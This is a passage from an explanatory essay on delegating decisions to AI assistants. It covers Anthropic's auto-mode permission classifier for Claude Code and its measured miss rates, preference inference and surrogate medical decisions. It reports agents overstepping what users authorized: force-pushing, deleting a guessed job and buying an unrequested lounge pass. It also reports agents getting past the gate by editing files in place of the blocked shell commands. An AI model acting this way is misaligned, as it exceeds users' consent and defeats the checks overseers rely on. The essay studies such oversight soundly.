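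The second tier makes sense for the same reason as the trash folder in Ruth's case, because a mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. Auto mode also suspends some of the user's own rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because that rule would let almost anything bypass the classifier. Rules that tell the agent to ask first stay in force.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might cause a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also does not receive the results of the agent's actions, because a file or web page could contain misleading text.

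Anthropic's engineers tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. The classifier caught the most when it was given only the actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. The combination they chose has a drawback too. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

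The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic's March figures show the tradeoff:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
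| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more overeager actions through.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were overeager, the gate would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. So a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

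### Judging what the user authorized

The classifier is instructed to judge whether the user authorized an action, not whether the user would click "approve". According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. In a case from the March report, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The guess may well have been right, but the user hadn't identified that job, and it could have belonged to someone else.

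Some blocks are absolute, such as the built-in one on sending code or secrets to outsiders. Written exceptions, or a message from the user describing the exact action, can override others. Permission for one destructive action doesn't cover the next one unless the user says so. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met.

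Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to tidy her files, and it proposes permanently deleting everything more than five years old. A program that predicts her clicks might allow this, because she approves nearly everything. A gate like Claude Code's should block the deletion because she never mentioned deleting anything, even if she has approved a hundred requests that week.

This approach depends on what users spell out, and they rarely list everything an agent shouldn't do. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing the statement of consent from otherwise identical prompts raised the rate of overeager behavior in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. The classifier also rereads limits stated in the conversation each time, so they can be lost when the software condenses a long session, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must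 never happen.

### Why approvals are hard to learn from

According to Anthropic's August figures, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with 93% in the March report. A program that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time but would never block an action.

A more useful program could easily score lower than one that always predicts approval. Out of 1,000 prompts, users approve 970 and refuse 30, so always predicting approval is 97% accurate. Suppose another program correctly predicts 15 of the refusals but also predicts a refusal for 20 prompts that users approve. Its accuracy is 96.5%, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would choose the program that always predicts approval.

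Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan may just mean asking for changes to it. Still, the difference suggests that people are willing to push back when they get one substantial question instead of dozens of small ones.

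Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

Approval fatigue also makes it unclear what an approval means. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

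Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not, by itself, count as evidence that someone wants the system to make the same decision in future. An assistant that learns from Ruth's approvals therefore has a serious problem. If she approved its last 50 requests because she was tired, it will learn to predict the answers she gives when tired, and its predictions will appear highly accurate.

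Being careful in general doesn't seem to solve this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavier users hear about more incidents.

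### A thousand planted commands

To find out what people do when a request is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

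The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Gate allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The gate's decision matched the person's in only 247 cases, or 23.5%, which makes it a very poor predictor of what these people would click. A program that approved every command would have matched their decisions 86.4% of the time, and a perfect predictor would have approved 910 dangerous commands.

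The low agreement applies only to dangerous commands. In ordinary work, the gate and the user both allow nearly everything, so their overall agreement would be high.

A defender of the proposal could reply that the gate should predict what testers would decide if they read and understood the command, rather than what they click. Presumably almost all of them would have refused it. By that standard, the gate was right 89% of the time and the testers' clicks were right 13.6% of the time. This is a good reply, but informed decisions are harder to observe than clicks. To measure how often the gate was right, someone had to plant commands already known to be dangerous.

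Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. In the act-or-ask rule, this would lower r, the share of bad actions the reviewer catches, from 0.17 to 0.05. But even the fresh testers approved five of every six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone might not have made them good reviewers. If every command had needed approval from both a person and the gate, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the gate alone.

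Real users would probably do better than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favored the classifier, since it has a long list of dangerous things to block. And Anthropic was studying its own product, which it had a commercial interest in making the default. These factors seem unlikely to account for a gap of 75 points, but the gap could be much smaller for people working on their own code.

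People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 participants with no software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%, so they approved nearly half of the overreaching actions the model sent them.

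The sessions were short, and each request described the action in plain language, which probably helped. But the overreach was also milder than a destructive command. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third of those who reviewed everything let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Nobody had asked for either action, but a participant who approved the pass may have wanted it. Counting that approval as a failure assumes that the original task determines what the assistant may do, even after the user agrees to more.

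### What the gate misses

In March, automatic approval let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). These are the most informative errors in Anthropic's test, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

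In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred too much consent from what the user had said. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. The engineers tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix made the classifier worse overall. They called automatic approval "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and a substantial improvement for people who had turned the approval prompts off.

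Anthropic later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

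Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work, such as changing live systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall without any improvement in safety.

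An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, reach or risk of the action was not. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the gate missed 81% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of these actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

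The second tier was a particular weakness in cleanup tasks, where the gate missed 92.9% of unsafe actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited a file to the same effect. The gate treats such an edit as routine, though it would have reviewed the equivalent shell command.

Ji and colleagues say that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. But the results fit the pattern in Anthropic's own misses. The classifier is least reliable when the user's words are ambiguous, as they often are when people talk to assistants.

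The classifier can also misjudge an action because the command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code too. A gate that receives only the command and the conversation can't distinguish the two cases.

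The researchers compared auto mode with five other existing systems. Across the six, harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks on one benchmark, and in 35.3% to 94.1% on another in which ordinary-looking commands ran tools that destroyed files. With Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a model, and undoes them if the model rejects them, the rates fell to 6.7% and 7.8%. The researchers built Caper themselves, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the results don't measure the product that Anthropic ships. But ordinary-looking commands can still do harm, and better predictions of what the user wants would not prevent that.

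After Anthropic published its August results, the programmer Willison accepted that the gate is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible, but the planted commands suggest that users will need to review these changes more carefully than they usually review permission prompts.

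## Where copying a person's choices serves that person badly

In Anthropic's test, the automatic gate did better than the testers because it disagreed with them about most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic knew who was right because it had planted the commands. Ruth's assistant has no such record of which choices are right. If it predicted and copied every choice she would make, it would do only as well as she does, and some of her choices turn out badly for her or for someone else.

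### When a perfect copy is a poor delegate

| Reason | What Ruth would do | What goes wrong if the assistant copies her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slip | Now and then she picks the wrong month when booking a train | It books the wrong month just as often |
| Missing information | She would accept a lunch in town | It has read that the trains aren't running that day, and she hasn't |
| Weakness of will | At midnight she plays one more episode, and regrets it at breakfast | It queues the episode |
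| Changed circumstances | She has ordered peanut butter for years, but a nephew with an allergy has just moved in | It orders another jar |
| A task she does badly | She takes the first price a phone company offers, which is why she asked the assistant to negotiate | It takes the first price |
| Effects on other people | She forwards a friend's medical news to the whole family | It forwards the news, and the friend suffers for it |

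Ordering the peanut butter is a failure to predict Ruth. She would say no if the assistant asked her today, so a perfect predictor of her present answer wouldn't order it. But real predictors learn from the past, and this one may not have heard about the nephew. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, describes a subtler version of the problem, in which an agent keeps acting on the past preferences of a person who is trying to change. If Ruth wants to read more history and her assistant keeps ordering thrillers, its predictions may stay accurate partly because it gives her few chances to choose anything else.

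Forwarding the friend's medical news is a different case, because Ruth may never regret it. Neither better knowledge of Ruth nor her approval would reveal the harm.

### Dropping the noise

Random slips are the one case that good prediction tends to fix. If Ruth usually picks the right month, a program that always picks it will match her choices more often than one that makes random mistakes as often as she does. So a developer who only tries to maximize accuracy will remove most of her slips without meaning to.

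Psychologists noticed this effect long ago. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used only 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was more likely psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores, choosing the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

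The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. In 86% of cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than their psychologists.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". A bored, tired or distracted psychologist rates the same scores differently, whereas a formula always rates them the same way. But the formula also loses any good judgment that a weighted sum can't express. By his figures, perfect consistency raised the average correlation by about 0.07 and the lost judgment lowered it by about 0.05, for a net gain of just under 0.03.

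It would be natural to conclude that the formulas had distilled each psychologist's expertise. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tested that idea by comparing them with formulas whose weights were random, except that each score counted in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome in five studies:

| What people were judging | The judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
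| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fitted formulas beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights did about as well, and those with equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. He knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicting bankruptcies narrowly beat their formulas, but Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the data.

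This supports delegation, because an assistant may not need a detailed copy of Ruth to decide more consistently than she does. It also means that outperforming her is poor evidence that the assistant understands her.

Making choices more consistent doesn't correct shared or systematic mistakes. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, most of the random error cancelled out, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). If Ruth always buys too much insurance because she misunderstands the terms, a formula fitted to her choices will consistently buy her too much as well.

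Modern models can also outperform the people they learn from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of human chess games, and it sometimes outplayed everyone in the data. They credit a setting that makes the model choose its most probable move more often, which filters out rare blunders. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, list this "skill denoising" as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources.

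But chess games and diagnoses have outcomes that don't depend on what the judge wants. When Ruth departs from her habits, she may have made a mistake or she may have a reason, and smoothing out her exceptions removes both the mistakes and the reasoned choices.

### Jobs people hand over because they do them badly

If Ruth is a poor negotiator, the assistant has to negotiate differently from her to be of any use. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI advisor suggested offers, in another a coach commented on the player's own offers, and in a third a delegate could make the offers itself. All three used the same model, which bargained better than people did.

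More players preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. With the advisor and the coach, players changed or ignored the AI's proposals and went back to the kinds of trades people make unaided. An agent that perfectly predicted their offers would have made the same weaker trades.

The delegate also helped players who weren't using it. They gained 21.6% more when someone else in the game used it, because its offers tended to benefit both parties. A delegate that faithfully copied its user's choices would have lost that benefit too.

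The experimenters set the value of each chip, so it was clear which trades were better. For a phone contract, price is a reasonable substitute for those values, but Ruth may also want the call to be over in five minutes.

### Guessing what lies behind an order

An agent could use Ruth's choices to try to work out what she wants, and then serve that instead of repeating the choices. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should give way when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

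In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters to them, while the robot has to learn this from the orders. The person sometimes errs, and is less likely to make a mistake when it would be a bad one. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as what the person gains, on average, from the robot's use of its own judgment:

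autonomy advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, and so does a perfect copy of Ruth, because it does what she would have ordered. A robot can do better only if it sometimes disobeys.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best possible robot considers every set of preferences that could explain the person's orders so far, weighs them, and picks the action that is best on average. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, its advantage over the obedient robot approaches the largest possible, and it ends up following only the orders that are best. The worse the person's orders, the more it can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn, because careless orders are poor evidence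 of what someone wants.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to book a $65 train when a $50 one takes just as long, and the assistant's model of her includes only price and travel time. If she misread the prices, booking the cheaper train saves her $15. But if she has a bad knee and the $65 train has step-free boarding, which is worth $50 to her, booking the cheaper one leaves her $35 worse off. The model includes no reason for her to pay more, so the assistant treats her choice as a mistake in both cases.

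In the simulations, when the robot's model left out features that mattered, the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot obeyed more often than it needed to, but it still served the person better than blind obedience would have.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain each order separately. If the model often can't, the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this avoided much of the loss. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant can't explain one of her choices, it may be missing something about her.

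### One record, several sets of wants

Milli and colleagues' robot starts with an assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, even perfect prediction can't establish what someone wants. They split a person into a set of goals and a *planner*, which contains all the person's biases and bad habits. The planner turns the goals into choices, which are all an observer sees.

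Suppose Ruth has a gym membership that she never uses. Every month she can renew it or cancel it, and every month she renews. Here are three explanations:

| Her goal | Value of renewing | Value of canceling | How she chooses | Predicted choice | What would serve her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To keep the membership | 1 | 0 | Picks what she values more | Renew | Renewing |
| To be rid of it | 0 | 1 | Picks what she values less | Renew | Canceling |
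| None | 0 | 0 | Renews out of habit | Renew | Either |

All three explanations predict her choices perfectly, and ten more years of renewals would fit each equally well. The second, that she picks what she values less, describes many gym members if it means that they put off anything involving a phone call.

In general, any goals can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. Crude explanations like the ones in the table are among the simplest available. By their informal argument, a realistic account of Ruth would be more complicated, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. And for any realistic account there is another, about equally simple, in which both the goals and the planner are reversed.

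In practice, an observer would look at Ruth's choices in other situations. If she canceled as soon as the gym offered a one-click button, most people would conclude that she had wanted to leave all along. But that conclusion assumes the effort of canceling was an obstacle to what she wanted rather than part of it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as choosing well, and an observer can't derive them from observation alone.

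People constantly make these judgments about one another and often agree, so they must share many of the assumptions. A language model has presumably picked up many of them from human writing, so it may guess Ruth's goals well. But its score for predicting her choices can't show whether its guesses about her goals are right.

### One more episode

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping someone will take it away.

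Their model applies this to online content. A user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side simply goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the reflective side is still getting something out of the session. While it is, each item is worth v, and whatever else the user could be doing is worth W per item. For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

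items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula is the viewing that the user wants, and the second is the overrun. Suppose Ruth gets v = 2 from each video and W = 1 from doing something else:

| Videos on offer | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
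| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as she will put up with | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these selections keep Ruth watching for ten videos, but one leaves her 10 points better off and the other leaves her no better off. If p rises any further, she expects to lose by opening the app, so she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if a service keeps making its content harder to stop watching while v and q stay the same, viewing peaks at the point where users gain nothing. The service in their model is trying to make people happy, and its only mistake is to assume that people want whatever they choose.

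An assistant that queued videos by predicting whether Ruth would press play could be equally accurate in every row. It might learn more from whether she opens the app, since in the model her reflective side makes that decision. This suggests giving more weight to choices she makes in advance than to those she makes in the moment.

But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. That is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. It won't always be right, and Ruth, for example, may sometimes be glad she stayed up.

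### The case for sticking to her choices

Building an assistant to serve what Ruth "really" wants instead would be paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good, and the interference could be extensive. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot devoted to satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible "would take control away from an irrational human".

A theory about what Ruth secretly wants would also be very hard to check. If the assistant predicts that she will renew her gym membership and she doesn't, the prediction was wrong. But if it cancels the membership because it believes she secretly wants to be rid of it, and she objects, it can explain her objection as trouble letting go. An agent in the off-switch game that was sure of its person's wishes could similarly dismiss a refusal as a slip. And since the same record can support opposite conclusions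 about Ruth's goals, a company that earned a commission from the gym could always find an explanation on which she wanted to renew.

A legal duty could limit this. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes requiring developers and operators of agents to act in users' best interests "within the scope of the delegated task" and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. An assistant that Ruth had told to negotiate her phone contract would then have to get her a good deal, but it would have no authority to ration her cigarettes.

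Choices can also be better evidence than what people say about themselves. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices, with real money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the instructions. Two old choices predicted the new ones as well as the instructions did. People apparently had trouble putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices. When participants chose between an agent that used their old choices and one that used their instructions, they picked the more accurate agent about half the time.

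But Ellis and Huang scored both agents on whether they matched people's later choices, so the comparison can't show which agent served people better. The agent that used past choices had its largest advantage with people who showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. They might take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, although the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. This could be a mistake or a reasonable preference for certainty. If it is a mistake, the agent that followed written instructions may have served these people better even though it predicted their choices less accurately.

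The strongest argument for copying Ruth's choices is that she can see when the assistant gets them wrong. It may buy cigarettes she would be better off without, but she knows what it is trying to do and can correct it.

### Letting the person decide what the agent is for

An assistant that suspects a difference between what Ruth would choose and what she would want can tell her about it. "You'd normally say yes to this lunch, but there are no trains that day" takes her a few seconds to read. This deals with most missing information and many slips, though she has to answer a question. It helps less with weakness of will, because if the assistant asks her at midnight, she still wants another episode.

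Another option is for the assistant to predict what she would endorse if she were informed, and to check those predictions on a small sample. On the first Sunday of each month, it could go through ten of its decisions with her, including the facts she hadn't seen at the time. Over a year, these 120 checks would reveal a common error, but probably not a rare one. Her considered answers may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about Allais's problem after hearing an argument. Whoever presents the facts therefore has some influence over what she endorses.

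Schrage proposes that the person decide beforehand which aim the agent serves. His *Agent Charter* is a set of standing instructions covering what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. In his example, a chief financial officer has told an agent to flag any supplier contract whose price rises by more than 5% at renewal. At 11 p.m. the officer tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and points it out instead of immediately complying or refusing. Under the charter, the latest instruction doesn't automatically outrank earlier commitments. The officer can still reverse them after saying which assumption, measure of success, constraint or trade-off has changed.

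His second device, *Reflective Escrow*, applies to consequential conflicts. The agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the person submits a revised instruction that changes one of those four things. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Schrage is a fellow, describes a version in which the agent holds a proposed decision and its reasoning before it acts. This version seems better suited to payments and deletions.

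A charter could handle Ruth's late nights. She might write, one afternoon, that the assistant should queue nothing after eleven unless she gives a reason. The assistant would then follow her choice rather than its own theory of her interests, and she could easily check whether it had done so.

The charter is still only what Ruth wanted on one afternoon. Schrage accepts that no "sovereign self" stands above the others, and bases the charter's authority on the person having written it after reflection and at some distance from temptation. That seems a fair reason to give the charter extra weight, but not to treat it as final.

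He also concedes that constant deliberation could take away much of the pleasure of acting without thinking, and that agents that "simply do things" may be more popular. He would therefore use these devices only for important decisions. The proposal is still theoretical. An obvious weakness of the escrow is that someone whose first instruction was good would still have to change it to get the work released, and at midnight she would probably make an arbitrary change.

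## Patients who cannot speak: does accuracy confer the right to decide?

Ruth can overrule her assistant or rewrite its charter only while she can communicate. Suppose a severe stroke leaves her unconscious, and her doctors need to know whether to put her on a ventilator. Her brother is at the hospital, and her assistant has years of her messages and an excellent record of predicting her decisions. Should the doctors follow her brother's judgment or the assistant's prediction?

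Hospitals face this question constantly, though so far no assistant has been involved. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to decide when key decisions came up. A *surrogate* then decides for them. If the patient hasn't named one in advance, most US states have a list of relatives in order of priority.

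Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if able. Ruth's brother therefore has a duty to predict her choice, which her assistant does well. But he has the authority to decide because she named him or because he is next of kin, and nobody tests how well he predicts.

In the widely accepted ranking that Funer and Hempeler describe, a surrogate should first follow any wishes the patient expressed beforehand, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document in which a competent person sets out how others should decide for them later. Without one, the surrogate turns to *substituted judgment*, using the patient's values, past choices and remarks to work out what they would presumably want. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the surrogate chooses what would benefit them most. The debate about prediction mostly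 concerns patients who left no usable directive. This group is large because many people never write a directive and many directives are too vague to settle the decision at hand.

### How well families predict

Because unconscious patients can't say whether a surrogate has predicted their wishes correctly, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still answer, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke and is unlikely to come out of it. Researchers ask whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

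Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have picked, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. Patients asked the same questions twice would presumably not always give the same answers, but families still get many of these decisions wrong.

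Surrogates often seem to start from what they would want for themselves. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) asked 153 people in relationships about a burdensome treatment that could restore a dying patient's health or leave the patient severely impaired, with odds of success ranging from 90% down to 10%. Participants said at which odds they would accept the treatment for themselves, at which they thought their partner would accept it, and at which they would accept it on their partner's behalf.

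On average, participants' predictions of their partners' choices were almost the same as their own choices. They may have been projecting, or couples may think alike; the researchers didn't question the partners, so the study can't tell which. But participants accepted more treatment for their partners than they predicted their partners would want. By the study's averages, someone who needed a 40% chance of success to accept the treatment for themselves would predict that their partner needed about 38%, but would accept it for the partner at about 33%.

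Even a surrogate who predicts correctly may not act on the prediction. In earlier interviews that Batteux and colleagues cite, surrogates said they felt responsible for keeping the patient alive and found it hard to set aside their own wish not to lose them. Couples who had discussed such situations felt they knew each other's wishes better, and people who felt this way were more confident in their decisions but no more likely to follow their own predictions. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

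Partners also overestimate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. About 82% felt they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want to be resuscitated, and others said they had no idea.

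Their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. Out of three questions, people who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right than people who said they didn't know them well. But they scored hardly any better than people who said they knew them "rather well", so a doctor could learn little from how sure a husband or wife sounded.

Another of the three questions was whether the partner would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely ever to regain the capacity to decide. Respondents got this right 81.3% of the time, but 94.6% of the sample wanted to forgo the measures, so a stranger who gave that answer for everyone would have been right more often. Even excluding respondents who said they had no idea, only about 91% were right.

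### Predicting with a rule or a trained model

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule nearly as crude as that. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the rule relied on whether the outlook sounded good or bad. It used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the surrogates' usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

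A *patient preference predictor* would improve on this rule by using data about which kinds of people want which treatments. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss participants to build what they describe as the first such predictor based on machine learning. One version used demographic facts, another the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were better than people's partners at predicting whether they would want resuscitation, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

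The result is less impressive when compared with the base rate. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey program, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model made only about a fifth fewer errors than that. If partners do no better than this constant guess, outperforming them is not a demanding test.

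Language models have reached similar scores. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng et al.) gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then leveled off. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a current one might predict better from the same answers. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025) had 15 people train an agent to act as their proxy for such decisions and reported 86.7% agreement with it. Fifteen people are too few to establish how accurate such an agent would be.

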